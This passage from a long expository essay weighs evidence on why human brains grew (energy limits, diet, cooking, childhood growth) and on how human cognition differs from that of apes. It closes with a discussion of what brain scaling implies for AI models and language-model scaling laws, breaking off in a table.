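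The paper cites the close match between predicted and observed feeding times in most of the large primates as support for its model. But the match is partly circular, because the paper did not measure how much energy the animals ate per hour. It estimated this by dividing each species' energy needs, taken from Kleiber's law, by its observed feeding hours, and then fitted a curve to the results. Dividing energy needs by the hourly intake from that curve should return roughly the original hours.

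A bigger problem is that the curve describes animals that mostly eat fruit and leaves. According to National Geographic, gorillas eat many leaves, which take longer to provide the same energy, and animal protein and fat might explain larger human brains without cooking. Cornélio and colleagues recalculated daily foraging time using a rate of 500 kcal per hour and a higher energy need to allow for moderate activity. Their formula gives about six hours for a 70 kg human.

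That rate is based partly on modern hunter-gatherers, who get about 430–1,000 kcal per hour. Their returns show how strongly the nine-hour result depends on an ape's diet, but not what early hominins could get from raw food, because modern hunter-gatherers cook and have better tools than early hominins did.

The timing of fire also fits the cooking account poorly. Cornélio and colleagues classify the evidence at 14 sites and find no strong evidence from before 790,000 years ago, when hominins kept hearths at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel. By then *Homo erectus* had lived for about a million years with a brain roughly twice the size of an ape's. Small, ancient fires may leave no recognisable trace, so *Homo erectus* may still have cooked some food. Cooking fits better with Gingerich's second period of brain growth, which began about 700,000 years ago.

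Cornélio's team also fed mice raw or cooked beef for four days and found similar changes in weight. Rachel Carmody and colleagues had earlier found that mice gained more energy from cooked meat and tubers than from the same foods raw. Cornélio's result weakens the case for cooked meat, but the experiment was short and did not include tubers. Brain growth seems to have required a richer diet, and meat, seeds and food processed with stone tools are more likely than cooking to have supported the first increase in brain size.

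### Slower growth in childhood

The brain uses an even larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. *The significance of the subplate* puts the brain's share of resting energy at 87% in newborns and 44% at age five. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) revised this pattern using brain scans that measured glucose uptake and brain volume from birth to adulthood. They found that the brain's glucose use was equivalent to 53% of resting energy in newborn boys and 60% in newborn girls, then rose to about 65% in both during childhood.

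The brain's glucose use peaked when the body was growing most slowly. After infancy, body growth slowed as that use rose, and it sped up again as the use fell. Kuzawa and colleagues argue that human children grow slowly because their brains need so much energy. This could help explain how a family fed a large-brained child, and it fits the long period of synapse formation described earlier.

The main objection is that both changes could be parts of a developmental programme that evolved for another reason, such as giving children more time to learn. Delaying growth also saves little energy directly. If new tissue takes about 5 kcal per gram to grow, a child gaining 2 kg a year uses only 27 kcal a day on growth, so most of the saving must come from having a smaller body to maintain. Slow growth in childhood can't free energy for an adult's brain, so adults still needed a better food supply.

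### Energy use in different regions

A cortical region's energy use depends on how much energy each neuron uses as well as how many neurons it has. In *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition*, Castrillon, Epp and colleagues (2023) compared energy use across networks in the human brain. According to Popular Archaeology, frontoparietal networks used about 67% more energy per gram than sensorimotor ones. Frontoparietal networks link frontal and parietal association areas and have expanded greatly in human evolution.

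The regions that used more energy also had more signalling through receptors for neuromodulators. Neuromodulators, such as serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, are chemicals that act slowly and change how neurons respond to other signals. Tissue, gene activity and molecular imaging data all supported the link between energy use and neuromodulators. Castrillon and colleagues suggest that human cognition depended on more neuromodulator activity as well as a larger brain.

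These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed energy use per neuron across the cortex. Neurons are sparser at the front of the human brain, so regions differ more in energy use per neuron than per gram. If the frontoparietal networks had 20% fewer neurons per gram, each of their neurons would use about twice as much energy as a sensorimotor neuron. The distribution of neurons among regions should therefore affect the brain's total energy use.

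But the study measured only humans, so it can't establish that this pattern evolved in the human line. Chimpanzees might have the same high-energy networks. The human brain as a whole uses slightly less energy per neuron than the average in Herculano-Houzel's data. If human evolution increased the energy use of association cortex, a decrease elsewhere must have offset it.

### Blood flow in fossil skulls

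Fossil skulls allow a rough estimate of how much energy the brains of extinct hominins used. The internal carotid arteries supply most of the blood to the front and upper parts of the brain, and each passes through a hole in the skull. In 2016 Roger Seymour and colleagues measured these holes in fossil skulls, estimated the width of the arteries from them, and used that width to calculate blood flow. Because blood carries the brain's oxygen and glucose, they treated flow as a measure of energy use.

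Across 11 hominin species, blood flow to the brain rose with brain volume to the power 1.41. Brain volume increased 3.5-fold over three million years, while blood flow increased about sixfold, so flow per unit of tissue rose by about 1.7 times. If each neuron used a fixed amount of energy and the number of neurons grew in proportion to brain volume, as the primate scaling rule holds, the exponent would be near 1. Seymour and colleagues suggest that later brains had more connections and more active synapses, which would be a change in organisation.

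A later study by the same group complicates this interpretation. In 44 living species of monkeys, apes and their close relatives, the exponent was 1.03, close to what Herculano-Houzel would expect. Living great apes had up to twice the blood flow of australopiths whose brains were as large or larger. The steep rise in hominins may therefore result from unusually low starting values. Australopith brains might have used little energy, or the method might underestimate their blood flow. In a common model of blood vessels, flow rises with the cube of an artery's width, so a 10% error in width changes the estimate by about a third. Modern human brains also use less glucose per gram than those of baboons or macaques, so human tissue is probably not exceptionally active overall.

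### What a limit on energy can explain

The Conversation (2023) gives the usual explanation that large brains are rare because their benefits seldom outweigh the energy they require. It also argues that regional differences in energy requirements can't explain how hominins escaped this limit, and that the explanation must be their ecology, particularly a dependable, high-quality diet. This is a good explanation of why few lineages evolved large brains, but the limit is not absolute. Cornélio and colleagues calculate that a gorilla weighing 100 kg instead of 110 kg could support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion on the same intake. A smaller gorilla would probably eat less, as Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel assume, but it could still support several billion more neurons. Gorillas may have small brains because a large body helped them more than extra neurons would have.

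The energy a neuron uses doesn't measure how much it contributes to ability. Suppose an extra billion neurons used 6 kcal a day and improved a hominin's foraging enough to bring in another 5 kcal. Selection would tend to remove them. If a richer food source then raised the return from foraging by half, the same neurons would bring in 7.5 kcal and selection would favour them, even though they did exactly what they had done before. Brain growth therefore shows that the benefits of extra neurons for survival and reproduction came to outweigh their energy demands, but it doesn't show whether each neuron added a lot of ability or very little.

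## What humans do that apes do not: capacity, new abilities and culture

Only behavioural evidence can show how much ability extra neurons add. Psychologists explain the gap between what humans and apes can do in three main ways. Some think humans store and process more information of every kind. Others think human evolution added a particular ability, such as comparing relations or remembering the order of events. A third group credits language and the knowledge people learn from earlier generations.

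On the scale view of the brain, we would expect humans to have more capacity than apes, while a particular new ability in humans fits the organisation view better. Culture complicates both views, because it could turn a small difference between brains into a huge difference in behaviour.

### More capacity

In 2024 the psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argued that a single general increase explains the whole gap. By information capacity they mean how much information per unit time a mind can store and pass between its systems, such as memory, attention and learning. They make three predictions:

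- Other species should have some success at every task that supposedly defines humans.
- Humans should do better even at very basic learning and memory tasks.
- A small increase in capacity should sometimes produce a new kind of behaviour.

There is plenty of evidence that animals partly succeed. Some chimpanzees and capuchins learned one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching others, but only children aged three and four learned a three-stage solution. Chimpanzees use about 20 different tools, but animals rarely use one tool to make another. Partial success is the least demanding of the predictions, because an animal may succeed by a simpler method than people use. In one task, an animal has to get food out of a tube with a stick without dropping the food into a trap. Chimpanzees and rooks that had mastered one tube could handle similar tubes but not ones that looked quite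 different, so they may have learned more about how the tube looked than about traps.

The results on basic tasks are more informative. Cantlon and Piantadosi compiled these figures from earlier experiments:

| Task | Other primates | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the odd object out of three: trials needed to reach 90% correct | 2,208 (chimpanzees), 3,508 (monkeys) | 203 (aged 3–5), 96 (aged 6) |
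| Learning to recognise images | 3,500–5,000 in 3–5 years (baboons) | Over 2,500 in 5 hours |
| Finding matching pairs of cards | Fewer than 4 cards (chimpanzees and macaques) | 12 cards |
| Repeating a sequence of positions | 3–4 items (baboons) | Up to 6 items |
| Recalling the places of six briefly shown numerals | 65% correct (chimpanzees) | 80% correct |

In the odd-object task, the animal tips over one of three wooden objects to find food. Chimpanzees needed about 11 times as many trials as the younger children and 23 times as many as the six-year-olds. Neither species is likely to have evolved a special ability for wooden objects, so the result looks like a general difference in learning.

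But the number of trials doesn't follow brain size closely. Brain mass increases by a larger factor from macaques to chimpanzees than from chimpanzees to humans, yet chimpanzees needed only about a third fewer trials than monkeys, while children needed less than a tenth as many as chimpanzees. The older children also learned twice as fast as the younger ones, although brain size changes little between those ages. Perhaps capacity matters most above some threshold, or perhaps the children were quicker because they already knew the idea of an odd one out and had words for it.

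The numeral task also shows a much smaller gap than the others. With five numerals, chimpanzees were generally within the human range, although they had practised for a year. This makes it harder to say that apes have less capacity in general, unless capacity differs from task to task. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that capacity may differ in this way and that it is hard to measure directly. But without a measure that is independent of the tasks, "more capacity" may just restate which species did better.

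### How four items could make a difference

To show how a small increase could lead to a new kind of thinking, Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model that learns rules. The model receives a string of letters and looks for the shortest program that would produce it. It builds programs from a few operations, including *pair*, which joins two things, and *repeat*. For the string abbabbabb, it can find

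repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3)

The inner *pair* makes bb, the outer *pair* puts an a in front to make abb, and *repeat* produces abb three times. Changing the 3 to a 5 extends the pattern to fifteen letters. The learner therefore has a rule it can apply to new strings, rather than only a memory of this one.

A program captures a pattern only if it is shorter than the string. Suppose, for illustration, that each letter, number and operation counts as one unit. The program above is seven units long (*repeat*, *pair*, a, *pair*, b, b and 3) and the string is nine, so the program saves two. If the learner can hold only six letters and sees abbabb, the program is still seven units long, one more than the string. Even a perfect learner would then do better to memorise the letters. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared every possible string with its shortest program and found that learners who hold fewer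 than four or five items would discover almost no patterns.

They also point out that many complex ideas need at least four items. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" has four terms. A learner can't tell from AB or ABA that the sequence repeats, and needs to see ABAB.

The model makes the threshold plausible. It shows that a learner needs enough memory, but it doesn't show that memory is all apes lack, because it gives every learner the same operations from the start. An ape could remember abbabbabb perfectly and still have no equivalent of *repeat*. The exact threshold also depends on which operations the model includes and how much capacity each one takes up. If chimpanzees really can hold five items, they are already near the point where simple patterns should start to appear.

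A result from computer science supports the broader idea that more memory can allow new kinds of computation. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log n) for an input of n symbols, it can recognise only "regular" patterns, such as abb repeated any number of times. It can't check whether a string of a's of any length is followed by exactly as many b's, because that requires counting. However, the theorem is about how memory grows with the input, and every brain has a fixed limit, so by the theorem both people and apes are restricted to regular patterns.

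The theory's biology is its weakest part. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute greater capacity to higher neuron density in the cortex, but neuron counts suggest that the human cortex is less dense than the primate rule predicts. They could rely on the total number of neurons instead, since the human cortex has about twice as many as predicted for a chimpanzee's. But they also use density to explain why crows and their relatives match primates on many tasks, and total number explains this less well, because a raven has only about a sixth of the number predicted for a chimpanzee. They also place elephants among the animals with the best self-control, although the Asian elephants in the 36-species experiment did very badly.

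### Relations between relations

Seeing that a dog relates to a doghouse as a bird relates to a birdhouse requires comparing two relations instead of two objects. To test this skill in animals, researchers show a pair of shapes, such as two identical circles, and offer a choice between a pair of squares and a pair made up of a triangle and a star. Neither choice contains a circle, so only the relation "same" links the circles to the squares.

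In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) reject Charles Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ only in degree. They claim that humans come far closer than any other animal to a *physical symbol system*, a system that thinks by combining symbols according to rules, especially in reasoning about relations. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon sides with Darwin but adds that differences of degree can lead to differences in kind.

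Apes and young children often fail these tests. Chimpanzees pass more readily once they have learned a token that stands for "same", and children younger than four pass only when someone gives them a word for the relation. This fits the view that symbols turn a comparison of four things into a comparison of two labels. But according to Cantlon and Piantadosi, some crows and monkeys have passed simple versions of the test without symbols. Apes learned one of these versions more easily than crows did and performed about as well as three-year-old children.

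Failed tests may also exaggerate the difference between humans and apes. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which four-year-olds passed the relational test after practising an easier matching task, with no verbal instructions. The practice seems to have changed what they looked for. An animal that prefers to match objects may likewise be able to match relations but not realise that the test requires it.

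Several psychologists replied to Penn's team in the same journal issue. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, accepted that animals don't reason about relations as people do, but asked whether external symbols such as words produce the difference. Gentner and Christie (2008) argued that an inborn capacity for relations and a system of symbols strengthen each other, since children use analogies to learn language and language to make better analogies. Gardner objected that in nearly all the comparisons of children with chimpanzees that Penn's team cited, the tester could have accidentally given away the answer. Children may be better than chimpanzees at noticing such cues, which could make the gap look wider.

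The strict claim that only humans can compare relations is therefore probably wrong. Humans still seem to differ from apes in making such comparisons without special training and applying them to almost anything. But the capacity theory also predicts this difference, so these tests can't show which explanation is better.

### Recursion and mental programs

Recursion means applying a rule to its own output. "It is raining" can go inside "Mary thinks that it is raining", which can go inside another sentence. Some linguists regard this as the defining feature of human language. Cantlon and Piantadosi object that people also soon lose track of embedded clauses, as in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of embedding. They take this as evidence that memory limits recursion even in adults.

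Other linguists therefore define recursion more broadly, as the ability to join any two elements into a unit and then join that unit to something else. On this definition, even "Wendy ate marshmallows" is recursive, because "ate" joins with "marshmallows" and that unit then joins with "Wendy".

The most direct comparison involved macaques, American children and adults, and adults from an Indigenous Amazonian group. They all learned sequences of symbols and then saw new combinations. They could extend what they had learned either by nesting one pair of symbols inside another, as in ( [ ] ), or by remembering roughly where each symbol came in the list. People tended to nest, but macaques did so only after extra training. Crows later did at least as well as the macaques. Among the children, those with better working memory nested more.

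These results count against the view that only humans can learn nested patterns. They do not show that macaques and crows use the same rule as people, because animals can often solve such tasks with shortcuts. Nesting two pairs of symbols is also much simpler than embedding one sentence in another.

In 2022 Dehaene and colleagues proposed that only humans have an inner language of symbols, with which they build mental programs. This language could cover geometry and music as well as speech. The evidence includes tasks with geometric shapes, in which people do better than other primates. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that nobody knows which programs other species can learn, or whether memory is what limits them. Their own model also treats learning as a search for short programs, so the disagreement is narrower than it seems and concerns whether apes lack the operations from which people build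 programs, or have them but can't hold enough items in memory to make them useful.

### Memory for the order of events

Another, simpler proposed difference is memory for order. In *Memory for stimulus sequences*, Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) proposed the *sequence hypothesis*, that animals other than humans do not reliably remember the order of arbitrary events. Order matters in language, where "killer whale" and "whale killer" mean different things, and in tasks such as cooking, where an egg must be cracked before it is fried. The hypothesis allows for special skills such as birdsong, which evolved for particular sequences.

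One study collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In a typical experiment, a pigeon gets food for pecking after a red light followed by a green one, but not after green–red, red–red or green–green. Pigeons took about 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85% correct in such a task, while people got over 95% correct within 25. In another task, macaques reached 70% after 400 trials per sequence, and people reached 90% after 30.

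Ghirlanda and colleagues explain the difference with a model of *memory traces*. Seeing a stimulus leaves a trace of strength m, which grows towards 1 while the stimulus is present and fades towards 0 afterwards:

dm/dt = r_up·(1 − m) while the stimulus is present

dm/dt = −r_down·m once it has gone

The constants r_up and r_down set how fast the trace grows and fades. The animal doesn't store the order itself. It has only the strengths of the traces when the sequence ends, and it confuses sequences that leave similar strengths. Suppose that a trace covers half the remaining distance to 1 in each second a stimulus is present, and loses three-quarters of its strength in each second without it. With stimuli lasting one second, the four possible sequences leave these traces:

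| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.125 | 0.5 | – |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| BA | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 |

An animal with this kind of memory should find AB hardest to tell from BB, easier to tell from BA, and easiest to tell from AA. Animals showed this order of difficulty in some of the experiments, while people learned all three distinctions at about the same speed. Across 68 sets of data, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. This fit is good, but less impressive than it sounds because the team fitted the model's constants to the same data.

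The collected experiments also provide some evidence against the capacity theory. If capacity rises with the number of neurons, some species should learn sequences much faster than others, but Ghirlanda and colleagues found no significant difference between species (p = 0.20). However, most of the data came from pigeons and rats, so the researchers could easily have missed a real advantage for primates.

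None of these experiments included great apes, so Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested four bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*. A screen showed two colours in a row, each either blue or yellow. The bonobos had to press the left button for one of the two mixed sequences and the right button for the other three sequences. After an average of 2,370 trials, they still got only about half the trials for each sequence right. Five students averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials, without being told the rule.

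One of the bonobos was Kanzi, whom researchers had taught to communicate with symbols. Over the whole test he got 61–63% of trials right for every sequence, but this is no evidence that he knew the order. After a mistake, the same sequence came up again until he chose correctly, and those repeats counted towards his score. An animal that guessed each new sequence and switched buttons after every mistake would score 67%.

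The same study found that bonobos forgot even single colours quickly. Kanzi matched a colour 85% of the time with no delay, 71% after two seconds and 55% after ten, when he was no longer clearly above chance. Such fast forgetting would help explain poor memory for sequences, but it also suggests a general problem with arbitrary stimuli rather than one specific to order. A direct test of the trace model on two bonobos was uninformative because changing how long each picture stayed on the screen had no clear effect on their choices.

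### The dispute over arbitrary tasks

Reindl and colleagues suspected that bonobos fail such tests because colours and buttons have no meaningful connection, so they designed a task in which order has a physical effect. The experimenter drops two items, one after the other, into an upright tube that the animal can't see into. A ball of paper towel blocks the tube and catches food dropped after it, but food dropped first falls into a box below and is lost. The animal should point to the tube only when the towel is followed by food, and otherwise choose a smaller reward. In a second version, order still determines whether there is a reward, but the reward comes from a separate box, which hides the reason order matters.

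Three chimpanzees completed the planned 300 trials of the physical version without passing. A chimpanzee called Masindi passed after 324 trials. No chimpanzee finished the other version, so the team couldn't test whether the physical connection had helped. Almost all the monkeys that attempted the second training phase failed it, and none took the test itself.

Results were clearer in children aged 3 to 11, who got 78% right in the physical version and 52% in the arbitrary one. Only the 11-year-olds did equally well in both. Adults scored 81% and 69%. Reindl and colleagues conclude that arbitrary tasks partly measure whether someone thinks to attend to order. People learn to do this as they grow up, through songs, recipes, counting and school tests.

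In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) replied that the chimpanzees had struggled once again and that people had learned much faster. They added that memory traces could explain the apes' performance, a possibility Reindl and colleagues hadn't considered. They are right that the chimpanzee results give little reason to revise the hypothesis. One success after 324 trials shows that a chimpanzee can do the task, but not that the animal remembered the order faithfully or that the earlier tests underestimated apes.

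The children's results are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Seven-year-olds clearly use word order, yet they did no better than younger children in the arbitrary version, so poor performance doesn't prove poor memory for order. Poor memory could still explain the bonobos' results, though, because they had over 2,000 trials in which to work out what mattered, while the children had only 12 test trials.

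Sentences are better evidence that an ape can use order. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a bonobo that could distinguish "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". Memory traces might be enough to tell two such sentences apart, but applying the difference correctly to new instructions requires more than noticing that they sound different. It seems likely that apes can use order when it means something to them but learn arbitrary orders very slowly.

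A more recent experiment suggests that order still affects monkeys and apes less than it affects people. In *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity*, Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026) taught two macaques and the bonobo Kanzi to touch a rounded shape, then a squared one, then a pointed one. The researchers then replaced one of these with an ambiguous shape. People tend to see a half-rounded, half-squared shape as rounded if it appears in the rounded shape's place. The three animals showed no such effect. Kanzi's training with symbols evidently wasn't enough to produce it, but three animals are too few to generalise to their species.

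### Social learning in two-year-olds

Another possible explanation is cultural, in that apes may lack whatever ability lets people learn from each other. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving a large set of tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. If humans just have more general intelligence, the children should have done better at everything. The team instead expected them to be ahead mainly in social skills.

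Tomasello and Moll (2010) report that the three species performed very similarly on physical tasks, which involved space, quantities and causes. The children did much better on social tasks, which involved imitating others, communicating by gesture and reading intentions. Scores on the different tasks also showed no single general factor. Tomasello and Moll conclude that the results are incompatible with a simple difference in "cerebral horsepower".

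This is good evidence that young children have unusually advanced social skills. It is weaker evidence that the two species have equal physical skills, because the researchers chose children at an age when their physical skills are about the same as chimpanzees', according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). Children later pull ahead. In the tube-trap task, they begin to apply what they have learned to rearranged tubes at four to five years old, which apes generally don't do.

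The missing general factor doesn't rule out a general increase in capacity either. Individuals who did well on one task did not reliably do well on others, but humans as a species could still have more capacity for all the tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that learning from others needs more capacity than learning on one's own, because the learner has to follow someone else's pace. A general increase might therefore show up first in social tasks. This is possible, but it would let the theory explain almost any pattern of scores. The children may also have found the experimenters' gestures easier to read because the experimenters were human.

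### Knowledge held by groups

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that human intelligence lies in groups as much as in individuals. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart*, he gives the example of European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia. Many couldn't find food or make suitable clothing in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers had human brains of normal size, but they lacked knowledge that no one could work out alone in time.

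If groups hold most human knowledge, larger and better-connected groups should accumulate more of it. Henrich cites research on Pacific islands, where larger populations had more sophisticated fishing tools. He also cites a rise in British innovation after cheap postage arrived in 1840. These examples are suggestive, but islands with more people may also differ in resources and trade, and Britain was changing in many other ways in 1840.

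Culture could turn a small difference between brains into a large difference in skills. Suppose each generation keeps a share r of the skills it inherits and invents ten new ones. The total then settles at 10 ÷ (1 − r). A group that keeps 80% ends up with 50 skills, and one that keeps 95% ends up with 200. Members of the second group are only about a fifth better at passing on skills, but the group has four times as many. The gap between human and ape behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how much their brains differ.

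Henrich also thinks the need to store cultural knowledge drove the threefold growth of the human brain. On this account, larger brains are both a cause and a result of culture. The stranded explorers show that modern people depend on cultural knowledge, but not that it made brains grow. Culture has also become far richer since the Pleistocene while brains have shrunk by about a tenth, so more culture doesn't always require a larger brain.

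Culture can't be the whole explanation, because something about the human brain makes cultural learning possible. A stranded explorer who joined an Inuit family could have learned to build a snow house and use a harpoon, but a chimpanzee could not. Henrich himself regards the ability to acquire culture as a product of natural selection, not a by-product of intelligence.

### Separating brains from upbringing

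If an adult human remembers more than an ape on a memory test, the human brain may hold more items, or the adult may have learned to pack more information into each one. Adults have had decades of language and teaching, and words let them treat a complicated idea as a single item. Someone who knows "hundred" need not think of ten tens, and someone who knows "aunt" need not think through the family relations. Comparing adults with apes therefore measures both effects together.

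A clean experiment would need four groups:

| | Grows up with human language and teaching | Grows up without them |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Ordinary children and adults | No ethical test |
| Ape | A few apes raised by humans | Most wild and zoo apes |

Most studies compare ordinary humans with ordinary apes, which differ in both brain and upbringing. Researchers can't deprive children of language to separate the two influences. Children who grew up without language also suffered neglect, so their cases can't isolate the effect of lacking language.

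Testing young children removes the effects of reading, arithmetic and school, but not all the effects of culture. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that people learn about 2,000 bits of information a day about the meanings of words. At that average rate, a child of two and a half would have learned about 1.8 million bits. Young children have also had years of pointing, toys and adults who ask them questions. Testing babies would reduce the effect of this experience, but their brains are far from mature, so a poor result would be weak evidence about what human brains can do.

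Apes raised by humans can be compared more fairly with children because their upbringing is more similar. In a study that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, a child and a bonobo had similar exposure to spoken language and a symbol keyboard from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced, including new sentences such as "Put the ball on the pine needles", but he had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly".

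A lack of exposure to language can't easily explain why the bonobo stopped progressing. His difficulty with two objects in one sentence fits a limit on capacity, as Cantlon and Piantadosi argue, but the lack of a special ability for grammar could explain it just as well. The comparison also rests on one child and one bonobo. Even in the same room, they may have had different experiences, because a child is more inclined to follow a speaker's attention and copy people. If that inclination is inborn, equal exposure still gives the child more to learn from.

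Better teaching might help apes further. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the early experiences that lead children to do so, but nobody knows what those experiences are. A more decisive test would use patterns of five or six items that human-raised apes had already shown they could remember. If the apes still missed the pattern while young children found it, limited memory would no longer be a good explanation.

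## The argument from primate brains to larger AI models

Some people who study AI treat the growth of the human brain as evidence about what larger AI systems could do. Evolution roughly tripled the size of an ape's brain, and the result could do mathematics and build rockets. If size made the difference in brains, it might do the same in artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units loosely modelled on neurons. The argument runs:

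1. The human brain is an enlarged primate brain.
2. The enlargement produced the abilities that apes lack.
3. Artificial networks gain from size in a similar way.
4. So more hardware will yield more intelligence.

The rival argument starts from organisation:

1. The human brain differs from an enlarged ape brain in its connections, cells or development.
2. Those differences produced the human abilities, and extra tissue would have achieved little without them.
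3. Artificial networks depend on their design in a similar way.
4. So better designs will yield more intelligence, and more hardware alone will not.

Both arguments assume that brains are a good guide to machines, so anyone who rejects that comparison should reject both. Their conclusions also conflict less than they seem to, because hardware could help a good design a great deal and a bad one hardly at all.

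### How far the human brain is an enlarged primate brain

Neuron counts support the first step of the scale argument fairly well for the whole brain but less well for the cortex. However, a brain can't triple in size and keep the same wiring, so "enlarged" can only mean that it grew according to the usual rules of primate brain development.

Some human features don't obviously follow from those rules, such as the strong middle temporal branch of the arcuate fasciculus and the slow maturing of synapses. These features support the rival argument, but nobody has shown that either one produces language, so the anatomy doesn't settle the second step of either argument.

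### Yudkowsky on the returns to brain growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks AI could improve very rapidly, but he doesn't base this on the size of the human brain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that the human brain processes information by better methods. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so he reasons that if enlarging an australopith's brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved from australopiths in much less time.

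This assumes that nothing else kept brains small. The energy a large brain needs could explain a long delay without any need for new algorithms.

His second argument concerns energy. In a species near equilibrium, one more unit of energy should add about as much to survival and reproduction whichever organ uses it, since selection would otherwise shift energy to the better use. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its usual work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and the rest of the body should use the energy saved. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. The Jevons paradox in economics is similar. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that their total spending rises.

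The growth of hominin brains suggests that the returns on brain tissue rose. Better algorithms could have raised them, but so could a richer food supply or rivalry with other hominins.

Yudkowsky draws a modest lesson for AI from hominin evolution. Hominins reached human intelligence without a hundredfold increase in brain size, so their history counts against models in which every step forward needs exponentially more hardware. He admits that this history shows very little about how much ability a larger brain adds when its algorithms stay the same. For instance, a brain 25% larger than average doesn't automatically make someone superintelligent, since some people with brains that large are not.

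He also ranks the ways of investing in minds, placing more minds at the bottom, larger or faster minds in the middle and better-designed minds at the top. But he thinks hardware and design multiply each other's value. He thinks it possible that running a stalled AI design on vastly more computing power would be enough to start it improving itself. So although he is a leading defender of organisation, he doesn't accept the strongest form of the rival conclusion, that hardware alone achieves little.

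### Cannell and Byrnes on scale and language

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, sees the human brain as a standard primate brain with a few settings changed, mainly its size and how long it takes to develop. He compares this to how OpenAI enlarged its GPT language models from one version to the next. By his estimate, a human brain gets perhaps ten times the effective training of a chimpanzee's. He attributes a factor of three to size, a factor of two to slower development, and "a bit" to changes in design. Size and slower development together give a factor of six, so design would have to contribute a factor of about 1.7 to reach ten, nearly as much as slower development.

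Cannell credits language with most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He puts a chimpanzee's lifetime of learning at about 10⁸ seconds (three years) and a human's at 10⁹ (32 years). Chimpanzees live for decades, so the lower figure makes sense only if most of their useful learning happens early. His main point, which doesn't depend on that figure, is that a chimpanzee learns mostly from its own life, while a person also learns from what others have said and written. This condenses the experience of everyone before them, so the amount a person can learn from grows with the population.

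He thinks this change can happen only once. AI systems already learn from human culture, so a bigger system would gain skills and knowledge without repeating the leap from apes to humans. He thinks the greatest advantage of digital minds would probably be their speed.

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain, questions whether the gains stop at the human level. If growth from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's made language possible, further growth might make something else possible. He also argues that one human would easily do better at science than a large number of chimpanzees working together at high speed. By analogy, a single mind three times the size of ours might do better than a large team of ordinary human minds.

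Cannell replies that a larger brain would certainly bring new abilities, but only as further skills, and wouldn't automatically change how knowledge accumulates. The remaining dispute is whether there are thresholds beyond language. Byrnes's argument requires only that one be possible, and his chimpanzee example makes that reasonable. The example doesn't show that such a threshold exists, or that size would be enough to cross it. It also doesn't separate the effects of size from those of organisation, because the human in it has the advantage over the chimpanzees in both.

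Yudkowsky had raised a related problem for the view that sharing knowledge was a one-time gain. If speech and writing had already achieved that gain, we would not expect the printing press to be followed by returns that seem larger than those of either. People may be only slightly past the point where knowledge starts to accumulate, and AI systems that could copy skills directly to one another might go much further.

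### Scaling laws for language models

The scale argument also depends on artificial networks improving with size, and researchers have measured whether they do. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its *loss* measures its prediction error. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the network), the number of training tokens D, or the training compute.

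The first widely used formula for language models came from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When data is plentiful,

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this exponent, along with 0.095 for data. Tripling the parameters multiplies the loss by 3^(−0.076), or 0.92, so the error falls by about 8%. Halving it would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

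Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, divided the loss into three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect model can't predict exactly what a writer will put next. The middle term is the error due to limited parameters, and the last is the error due to limited data. Their value for α was about 0.34, so tripling the parameters cuts the middle term by about 31% and leaves the other two unchanged.

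The 8% therefore refers to the whole error and the 31% to only part of it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) later fitted the same formula to another collection of text and found a value of 0.353 for both exponents, which lets us compare the two percentages. The small model in this table is an invented example, and the large one is about the size of Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team trained to test its formula.

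| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 70 billion |
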